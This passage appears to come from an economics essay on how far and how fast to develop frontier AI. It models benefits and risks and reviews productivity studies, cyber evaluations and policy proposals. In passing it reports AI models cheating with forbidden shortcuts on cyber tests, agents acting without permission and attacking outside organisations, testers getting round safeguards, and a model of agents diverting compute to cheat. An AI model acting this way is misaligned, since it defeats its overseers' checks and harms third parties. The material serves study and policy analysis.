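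Benefits and harms are both linear in this example, so without learning the best level would always be at a corner, either zero or the maximum. The optimum is interior only because of learning and irreversibility. Society learns too little if adoption is low, and if adoption is high it is left with too much activity it can't reverse when the activity proves dangerous.

Gans had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and then respond to. His argument is much weaker for extinction, because people can learn from using a system in time to stop only if its failures start small.

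Society may also learn a lot from a little use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a trial in which the first users reveal the most. In their model, the best policy is for the regulator to choose first between full release and a trial with a limited number of users, and after a trial to decide between release and withdrawal. A tax on expected harm works less well because developers' responses depend on how safe they think their product is, and the regulator cannot see what they believe.

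Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of the AI company Anthropic, which restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about its risks before deploying it more widely. *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a magazine article by Gans (2024), also recommended small-scale experiments instead of a pause. But some harms appear only after long or widespread use. A trial with a thousand users may reveal a faulty product, but it can't show what happens when most of the economy depends on it.

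### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice people probably learn from both use and the passage of time, and a developer usually knows more than the government. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a firm that can raise the level of a technology but never lower it. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble than society, because it bears less of the harm or collects more of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how willing the firm is to gamble.

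Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit". At each date, the regulator works out how far she would take the technology herself, given what she knows, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm may do as it likes below that ceiling and pays no tax. The regulator can raise the ceiling quickly after good news and hold it in place after bad news.

The paper proves that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result than the ceiling. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, she can't do better than control the technology herself, and the ceiling has the same effect. If the firm knows more, it may sometimes choose to stay below the ceiling. This does no damage, because the firm is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything alarming enough to hold it back should hold society back too.

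Of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one the regulator will never have reason to abandon, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters because a firm that expects the rule to change can act to influence the new one.

The guarantee holds even if the regulator knows little about the firm, but she still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful and how much harm it would do at each level of activity. If these estimates are badly wrong, the ceiling will be too. A ceiling also can't help when a firm is too cautious, as a developer under strict liability might be.

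In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Writing in mid-2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the letter seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The lack of significant harm is evidence that the next years will be safe if the danger is an unknown hazard rate, but if the danger is an unknown threshold, it shows only that the threshold lies above the systems built so far.

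### Can unknown risks outweigh any benefit?

All of these models assume that people can put sensible probabilities on the possible outcomes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that people cannot do this for the very worst outcomes, and that this uncertainty can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit calculation. He combined 22 studies of how far the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and added feedbacks such as methane from thawing soil. He estimated roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

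His theoretical argument depends on whether, as outcomes get worse, their probability falls faster than the value of an extra dollar rises. Suppose γ is 2, so that halving people's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them. If each further halving is one fifth as likely as the one before, it contributes four fifths as much to the expected value of a dollar, and the total is finite. If each is one third as likely, it contributes four thirds as much, and the total is infinite.

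Weitzman calls a distribution fat-tailed if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. As outcomes get worse, their harm then eventually grows faster than their probability falls, for any γ above zero. He argued that people who have to learn from experience how widely outcomes vary will arrive at a fat-tailed distribution, because no record is long enough to contain many extreme events.

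If an activity creates such a tail and abstaining doesn't, the best level is zero, whatever the benefits. But if the fat tail exists either way, the calculation compares one infinite loss with another and gives no answer. AI could easily be such a case, since it might cause some disasters and prevent others.

This result is known as the dismal theorem. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, the economist William Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which a wide range of uncertain situations do not meet. Weitzman (2011) later replied to critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem itself.

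For extinction, the assumption about preferences is the easier one to reject. Jones's utility function for a γ of 2, 7 − 1/c, falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. At a thousandth of today's consumption, utility is −993, so surviving at that level is a loss more than 160 times as great as death. The infinite total comes from outcomes like this, in which people stay alive with almost nothing. If death is the worst that can happen to anyone, the loss has a limit, and a small enough probability of it no longer outweighs every benefit. Someone who believes that AI could cause suffering far worse than death would have to allow for a much larger maximum loss.

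Weitzman recognised that the model needs such a limit. He proposed one like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole, and noted that the answer then depends heavily on the figure chosen.

If losses are bounded, a one-time decision depends on the average probability of catastrophe, which can be far from the most likely value. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that launching an AI system carries a 0.1 percent risk of extinction, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is really 20 percent. His average is about 2.1 percent. In Jones's model, faster growth alone justifies a risk of at most 1.9 percent when γ is 3, so he should refuse to launch, even though he thinks the system is very probably safe enough. If he could first run a test that reliably told the two cases apart, he would have a 90 percent chance of finding that he should launch.

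## What is known about the benefit and risk curves of frontier AI?

Researchers would need to measure AI's benefits and risks at three or more levels of capability to show that the benefits taper and the risks steepen. Two levels give only one slope, and detecting a bend requires at least two slopes. In an invented example, moving from one generation of AI systems to the next adds $100 billion a year of benefit and $20 billion of expected harm, and the generation after that adds $80 billion and $60 billion. The harm per extra dollar of benefit rises from 20 cents to 75 cents, regardless of the unit used to measure capability.

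Nobody has published figures like these for frontier AI. Economists have measured some of the benefits and security researchers have measured some dangerous skills, but they mostly studied different models. Tests of dangerous skills also don't measure how much harm results from them.

### From code written to software used

The best evidence on benefits comes from programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code with the developer, and autonomous agents complete tasks alone. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, and compared the two about half a year after adoption. The table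 shows what each tool added, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no figure |

Together the tools raised commits by about 180 percent. Releases rose by only 30 percent, but that figure covers just two of the tools, because autonomous agents could not publish a release themselves. In four large app marketplaces, new apps generally became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

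The gap between 180 and 30 percent shows how much activity is lost on the way to finished software, so it isn't evidence that benefits taper as tools get stronger. To test for tapering, we have to compare the tools on the same outcome. Autocomplete added 10 percent to releases and interactive agents added 20 percent, so the benefit curve steepened, if anything. This is weak evidence, because the margins of error are several points wide and different developers adopted each tool. The autonomous agents came out within months of the interactive ones, so they mainly show the effect of more autonomy rather than another level of capability.

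### Why benefits may come in steps

Demirer and colleagues attribute the lost activity to human bottlenecks. Suppose a team needs one day to write each release and one day to check it. If AI doubles the speed of writing, a release takes a day and a half instead of two, and output rises by a third. If writing becomes instant, output doubles, and better writing tools can add nothing more. The benefits of faster writing therefore taper off. But if a stronger system can also check the code, output can rise steeply again until some other human task limits it.

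A benefit curve of this kind has several steep stretches separated by flat ones, so it isn't concave. Someone who measured it on a flat stretch would underestimate what stronger systems could add. Demirer and colleagues found signs that the bottleneck is already moving, since agents helped with later stages of the work than autocomplete did.

Medicine could follow the same pattern. A system that suggests new drugs faster may save few lives if clinical trials still take as long, while one that could replace part of the trials might save many. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, mention new cures and abundant robotic labour as possible gains from more advanced AI, but they don't estimate how capable it would have to be. The medical part of the benefit curve is one of the least measured but also the most important, because in Jones's model halving the death rate justified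 far more risk than faster growth did.

### An experiment with thirteen models

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) comes closest to providing a benefit curve with many points. Merali randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of thirteen AI models or with none, on tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Each year of model progress cut task time by about 8 percent.

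Whether that counts as tapering depends on how we measure the benefit. If a task takes 25 minutes, the first year of progress saves 2 minutes and the second saves 1.8, so the savings shrink. But the number of tasks a worker finishes in an hour rises from 2.4 to 2.61 and then to 2.84, so output grows by more in the second year. Merali also fitted a constant percentage rate to the data, which assumes the shape of the curve instead of testing it.

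He found that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model cut the time by about 6 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Merali (2024) found a larger effect in an earlier experiment, in which 300 professional translators worked 12.3 percent faster for each tenfold increase. If either figure is right, benefits taper sharply when x is computing power, because each further time saving requires ten times as much of it.

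### If the frontier stood still

People could gain a lot on short analytical tasks by making better use of the models they already have. In Merali's study, experts graded the best models' unaided answers to such tasks above 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.35 working with AI, whichever model they had, so those with the strongest models turned in worse answers than the models gave on their own.

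Merali also estimated how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 percent), labour's share of costs (57 percent) and the gain per task (a 175 percent rise in output per minute, which allows for continued progress) to get 20 percent. But the gain per task in this formula should be the cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A 175 percent rise in output per minute cuts the labour needed for a task by 64 percent, and using that figure lowers his estimate to about 7 percent.

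We can use the same formula to estimate the productivity gain if models stopped improving. In the experiment, AI raised output per minute by 81 percent on average, which cuts the labour in a task by 45 percent and gives a productivity gain of about 5 percent. On these figures, existing models could deliver about 70 percent of the decade's gain if people used them for every suitable task. The formula leaves out scientific discoveries and new kinds of product, which may depend much more on stronger systems.

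Evidence also suggests that users need new models to keep improving. Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, within three weeks of its release. The gain in their commits fell back, then levelled off for months, and rose sharply only when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. If these developers had been learning to get more from the same model, the gain should have grown gradually.

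Surveys of whether AI has raised firms' earnings can't establish the shape of the benefit curve, because firms use several models at once and competition may force them to pass the gains on to customers.

### Dangerous skills in successive models

Measurements of dangerous skills cover newer models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into computer systems. In December 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks had risen from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 was passing 71 percent of AISI's expert-level tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

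AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in a human expert's working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, and that in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Two later models beat the faster trend. The curve is therefore convex if x is calendar time, but an attack that would take an expert twice as long doesn't necessarily do twice the damage.

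In December 2026, AISI published results for three successive OpenAI models on a test called Zero Energy, in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*. The test simulates a company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research systems. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

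Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol, the oldest of the three models, failed every time. The security company Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on other tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
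|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Median cost of a successful run | none succeeded | $429 | $168 |
| Simulated network attacks (Irregular) | 94% | 100% | no figure |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 85% | 100% | no figure |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 51% | 52% | no figure |

Zero Energy covers three levels of capability, but it doesn't show the shape of the risk curve. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so it must flatten eventually even if the danger keeps growing, and the falling cost suggests the models were still improving. The slope also depends on the test. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose by 100 percentage points on Zero Energy, but by 15, 6 and 1 points on Irregular's tasks. Neither Merali nor Demirer and colleagues studied a model that solved Zero Energy, so we can't compare these gains in dangerous skill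 with gains in output.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and one important Windows protection was off. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

### Why dangerous skills are not expected harm

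Expected harm also depends on how many people attempt attacks, how often safeguards stop them and how many targets are still vulnerable. If a new model doubles an attacker's chance of breaking into an unprotected network, but defenders use it to protect half of those networks, the expected damage stays the same, all else equal.

Safeguards have improved too. Between two generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round the safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, which DSIT describes as a roughly 40-fold improvement. But the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

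A developer's safeguards also give little protection once people can download a similar model and run it themselves. In 2025 AISI found that such open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months, as Help Net Security reports, and expects open models to match Astra during 2027. Safeguards on the strongest models may therefore mainly give defenders time to fix their systems.

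Records of actual attacks don't supply the missing evidence. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year to August 2026, 80 of them nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These figures don't measure damage or show which models the attackers used.

The NCSC says in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* that AI-assisted attacks have risen markedly since September 2026. But the attackers exploited old weaknesses, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks did become faster, more persistent and cheaper. Some of the increase may therefore come from wider use of existing AI systems, which would add to harm even if their capabilities did not improve.

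AI agents have also acted without permission. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all reported such incidents, and in the most serious one, OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations. In one exercise, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. These incidents are good evidence that the problem is real, but they don't show how fast it grows with capability. To measure that, researchers would need to know how often agents had the opportunity to misbehave, because stronger models probably get longer tasks and more freedom. People may also watch stronger models more closely.

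### One probability is not a curve

None of these tests measures the chance of an existential catastrophe, so estimates of it rely on judgement. Those mentioned earlier range from 5 percent, in the survey of AI researchers, to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, which Gan uses. They differ partly because they refer to different events, periods and policies, so we can't treat them as estimates of the risk at different levels of capability.

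Even if everyone agreed on the overall chance of catastrophe, that figure wouldn't show how the risk rises with capability. For example, a 10 percent chance over the whole path from today's systems to the strongest anyone will ever build corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, which could build up along that path in very different ways.

| How the hazard builds up | Risk in the first half of the path | Risk in the second half, after surviving the first |
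|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| Evenly | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Mostly early | 7.6% | 2.6% |

The total risk is 10 percent in all three rows, but stopping halfway prevents about three times as much risk in the first row as in the last. Forecasters could give separate probabilities for development that stops at today's level, stops at a stated higher level, or continues without a fixed limit. Their answers would still be opinions, but they would show how forecasters expect risk to change with the level of development.

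### Can benefits and risks be separated?

The basic argument treats capability as a single quantity that produces both benefit and harm. That assumption fits computer security fairly well. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test version of their own research platform for faulty settings and fixed several real problems. An attacker could use the same capability to find the same faults, so the outcome depends partly on whether the defender or the attacker looks first.

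Biology may be different, because a single skill there could add more danger than protection. Fist and Khan cite research showing that AI models can design working viral genomes and can answer questions about virology laboratory work much better than human virologists. They worry that defenders may not be able to produce protective equipment in time. But most people who use AI for office work or programming never need AI's virology skills, so they might lose little if those were restricted.

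A model's tendency to break rules also seems partly separate from its capability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often AISI found five models using forbidden shortcuts on cyber tests. The rates were 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8 for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Developers may therefore be able to reduce this danger without making their models less useful, although AISI's monitoring could have missed some cheating.

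Autonomy is harder to judge. The models that broke into Zero Energy worked alone for many hours, but much of the measured benefit came from AI that worked closely with people. Interactive agents added 109 percent to developers' commits, while autonomous agents added 34 percent. In Merali's experiment, AI raised workers' earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks. On tasks that required several steps with other software, the gain was only $0.34 a minute and could be due to chance.

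These results suggest that people could limit autonomy and keep much of the benefit. However, Merali gave his participants chatbots with little access to other tools, and the autonomous agents that Demirer and colleagues studied had only just come out in 2025. Autonomy has probably become more valuable since then, and AI that does medical research may need a lot of it.

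## Which assumptions favour limiting, pausing or halting frontier AI?

Nobody has measured how the benefits and risks of frontier AI change with capability, so anyone who wants to halt, limit or continue its development has to rely on assumptions about how they change. Most people in the debate agree that AI could do a great deal of good and also cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how dangerous the next stage of development is, how quickly safety research could make it safer, and what rivals would do in the meantime.

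### Halting development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems without understanding them, can't choose the goals a system ends up with, and would get no second try with a system far more capable than people. They expect superintelligence built with methods like today's to cause human extinction, whoever builds it, and call for an international treaty to stop development everywhere.

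If x is the capability reached, those who favour stopping indefinitely are assuming that the cumulative hazard between today's systems and superintelligence is so large that almost nobody would survive to enjoy the benefits. They don't have to assume the benefits are small. At a 99 percent risk that research could not lower, even Bostrom's extra 1,400 years of life would not justify a launch. But if research lowered that risk by a tenth each year, the wait under his rule would be 16 years. The case for stopping indefinitely therefore depends on safety research being slow as well as the danger being great.

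A halt can also make sense at much lower risks. In Jones's model, someone with a γ of 3 who counts faster growth as the only benefit should refuse any launch with a risk above 1.9 percent.

The best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that even if continued AI development would eventually be fatal, today's level isn't necessarily the best place to stop. Somewhat stronger systems might still be safe and might help to find cures, in which case a ceiling above today's level would be better than a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that nobody knows where the danger begins, so each step risks everything people already have. That answer is stronger if the next step would add little to people's lives than if major medical advances are only a step or two away.

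### Limiting speed or risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei believes "even an extra year or two" spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

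He assumes that safety research makes progress with time, and that today's models can teach researchers most of what they need to know. The benefit of extra time depends heavily on the rate of progress. If research halves the danger every five years, two extra years remove about a quarter of it. At the rate in Gan's models, which he fitted to a judgment by the AI Futures Project, they remove 87 percent.

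The AI Futures Project would limit risk more directly. Its 2026 proposals, as Gan describes them, include a monthly risk ceiling, minimum shares of computing power for customers and for transparent safety research, and limits on the model that companies use for research. A risk ceiling lets companies move quickly where development is safe, but it works only if assessors can estimate the risk reasonably well. A speed limit requires less knowledge of the risk but slows safe and dangerous work alike.

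In November 2026, Amodei put more weight on how companies build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and proposes principles for legislation. In Shavell's terms, he is saying that the harm curve depends heavily on care. If enough care can make the hazard very small, the best level of development may be high, and a slowdown is needed only until companies learn to take that care.

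In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. Experience with current models can't settle the disagreement, which is about systems that may be better than people at hiding their faults.

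### Preparing to slow down later

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a slowdown now.

Fist and Khan support a similar policy. They cite a forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will automate over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, but think it is unclear how much this would speed up progress, because shortages of computing power or data might limit it. They therefore recommend steps that would have few downsides if the danger proved exaggerated.

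Preparing the tools to slow AI can be the best choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose slowing AI costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50 if the danger is real, which has a 10 percent chance. Slowing it now isn't worthwhile, because the expected loss prevented is only 5. Preparing the tools costs 1, and society then pays the 10 only if it discovers that the danger is real. If it always finds out in time, preparation has an expected net benefit of 0.1 × (50 − 10) − 1, or 3. Preparation is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding out in time is more than one in four.

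If the danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, slowing down now is worth 15. Preparing and waiting is then better only if people would have a more than 80 percent chance of discovering the danger in time. Fist and Khan themselves can't rule out that automated research would bring advances as large as Claude Mythos's jump in cybersecurity skills every week or even every day. That pace would make the condition harder to meet because it would leave very little time to notice a problem and respond.

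### Carrying on without a slowdown

One argument against any slowdown is that a pause might never end. Governments could find it easier to extend a ban than to lift it, and people would then lose AI's benefits for good. Suppose launching now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and a pause would halve that risk but has a 20 percent chance of becoming permanent. If extinction is worth 0, a future without AI is worth 1 and a future with AI is worth v, then launching now is worth 0.8v and pausing is worth 0.8 × 0.9v + 0.2, or 0.72v + 0.2. Launching now is better if v is above 2.5.

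For people who care only about their own life expectancy, v is about 35 on Bostrom's figures, so they should launch. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, v is only about 1.4 even if AI brings infinite consumption and halves the death rate, so society should pause. Therefore, only someone who expects enormous benefits from AI and thinks a permanent ban fairly likely has good reason to oppose a pause for fear of losing the chance to launch.

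The US administration bases its argument on competition with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that America will stay ahead of China. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, while China's *Global Times* described the call as an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

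The strongest version of this argument is that someone would still build dangerous AI despite a slowdown, and that a less careful or more hostile country would be more likely to build it first. Rendall and colleagues answer that America might lose the race anyway, that racing could lead to war, and that the winner might lose control of its own system. They also argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. The case for racing is fairly strong if the main danger is that a hostile government will use AI to dominate others, but much weaker if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, because then it matters little which country builds it.

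### Why competing developers go too fast

Even a company that agrees with Amodei may not slow down by itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies going through the same dangerous period of development. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on building stronger systems. A catastrophe at any of them destroys everything all three own. If there is no catastrophe, finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

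If one company finishes a month later, discounting reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and the lower chance of winning the prize reduces it by another 2.5 percent. The delay also lowers the cumulative hazard, but only by a third as much as if all three companies waited. The company will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would lower the hazard by more than about 0.083. If a common rule delayed everyone, no company would fall behind, so the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the hazard by more than 0.0025.

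| | Share of computing power used to build stronger systems | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, no reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
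| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The first row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's scenario, assumed the 50 percent share, and set the strength of the competition to produce that share. The model therefore estimates what a common rule would change if companies raced this fast, but it doesn't show that they will. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent.

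The common rule's low risk depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that total computing power doubles every six months. A share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt, and development finishes in under six years only because of this doubling. By the end, that share is larger than all the computing power the companies started with. The second assumption is that safety research keeps lowering the danger at the same proportional rate for the whole period, until the hazard at each level is about 0.3 percent of what it would otherwise have been. If researchers ran out of easy discoveries, the final risk would be higher.

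The common rule isn't the social optimum either, because it maximises only the companies' value. It leaves out the deaths of everyone else, which would justify more caution, and most of the benefits to customers, which could justify more speed.

One careful company reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone would. If it cuts its share to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring. More competitors also make the race faster in this model. Gan reports a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), who found that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

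In September 2026, six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and outside audits. Gan notes that it sets no limit on speed. If the accord led all three companies in his model to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. That is a large improvement, but it would be larger if the companies did not also race faster. Under a common rule, the same amount of safety research would reduce the risk to 4 percent.

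Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if each published every discovery immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals would learn from whatever they released.

### When rivals can hold each other back

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which two firms advance until they stop permanently.

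Suppose each further step raises a firm's own profit by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 8 percent (the figures are invented). If both firms take the step, each gains about 2 percent, so together they should stop once the next step carries a 2 percent risk of destroying them both. But if one firm stops there permanently, the other can gain 10 percent by going on. So neither can rely on the other to stop, and both continue until the next step carries a 10 percent risk. Each firm is following the earlier rule for the best level, V′/V = H′, but counts profit taken from its rival as a gain.

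If the firms can see each other clearly, they stop at 10 percent, because each knows that the other will notice and stop too. If each is too slow to notice that the other has stopped, or strongly suspects that the other never will, both may race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring usually helps, but when trust is moderate it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and later resume, so each can threaten to race again if its rival does. Disaster is possible only when the stronger system exceeds a safety threshold that rises steadily over time. The firms race if the hazard is low and keep to a safe pace if it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety progress favours the safe pace, while secret work on unreleased systems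 makes it harder to sustain.

These firms count only their own lost profits. A risk too small to restrain them could still be far too large for everyone else, and a binding limit would do the most good in that case. In the middle range, an agreement with good monitoring might be enough. Self-restraint also depends on the firms recognising the danger, and they may not if they are more optimistic than everyone else.

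### What markets and households leave out

Markets may discourage some unsafe AI without any rule. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' work, for example to cheat on a test. As agents divert more, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable, so agents whose goals include profit have an incentive to return to it. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would reduce profits at all firms without reducing the agents' reward for cheating. The incentive to return to useful work therefore weakens as that risk grows.

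Investors ignore the risk that their AI adds for other firms. In the simplest version of Pinter's model, the economy can therefore build too much AI, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. In an example with two industries, however, one has too little AI. A small tax on AI in that industry lowers welfare, although the same tax in the other raises it, so a general limit could cut AI where more of it would help. Pinter asked AI models for plausible figures and found relatively little diversion using them, but those figures are guesses, not measurements of how agents behave.

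People may also want a halt because they have no way to insure themselves against losing their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a household receives 70 percent of all consumption and a sudden advance in AI might raise total consumption by half. If the advance goes well, the household's consumption more than doubles. If it goes badly, which has a 30 percent chance, most of the gains go to the owners of private AI firms and the household loses a quarter of its consumption. With a γ of 10, the household would give up 1 percent of its consumption forever to block AI, even though the winners could gain enough to compensate it. If the household could buy shares in the private firms, it would let development go ahead.

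That household is very cautious. Leaving aside extinction and the cost of blocking AI, the advance makes the household worse off on average only if γ is above about 5, while Jones's main examples use values between 1 and 3. AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns that its general result about blocking AI holds only if there is no extinction risk. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests a different remedy.

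In a more extreme example, AI multiplies output by ten but halves the household's consumption. A 30 percent tax on the winners would leave the household with 3.5 times its original consumption, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. A credible promise of such payments could remove this reason for a halt, but would not reduce the risk of extinction.

### Who pays for safety research

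A company can also do more safety research without slowing down by giving its customers less computing power. In Gan's compute model, this lowered the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, and from 25 to 14 percent in a less dangerous case.

Whether customers should fund safety research directly or accept slower development depends on how much computing power they would receive once development ends. The company would no longer need computing power to build stronger systems, so it may be able to give that power to its customers. They would then lose a lot from each month of delay and do better to fund the research directly. In Gan's main example, this is true if customers would receive more than 63.5 percent of the computing power after development, compared with 45 percent during it. Otherwise, slowing development is the better way to get a little more safety research.

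Slowing down also sacrifices less if a company already uses more than about 64 percent of its computing power to build stronger systems. Gan cites one frontier company whose 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to something other than serving paying customers. Some of that may be safety research or internal use, so the figure doesn't prove that the company is above the 64 percent threshold, but it makes the case for slower development stronger than the main example suggests.

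### A cap or a tax

A government that wants less of an activity can cap it or tax it. If the government knew the benefit and risk curves exactly, a cap and a tax would usually give the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman worked out which does less damage when the government is wrong about the curves.

In the earlier chemical works example, the marginal benefit of x tons is 12 − 2x and the marginal harm is 4x, in thousands of dollars. The government can either cap output at two tons or charge $8,000 a ton. If each ton is worth $3,000 more to the works than the government thought, the best output is 2.5 tons. The cap holds output at two tons, which is half a ton too low, while under the tax the works makes 3.5 tons, which is a ton too many. The mistake costs $750 a day under the cap and $3,000 a day under the tax.

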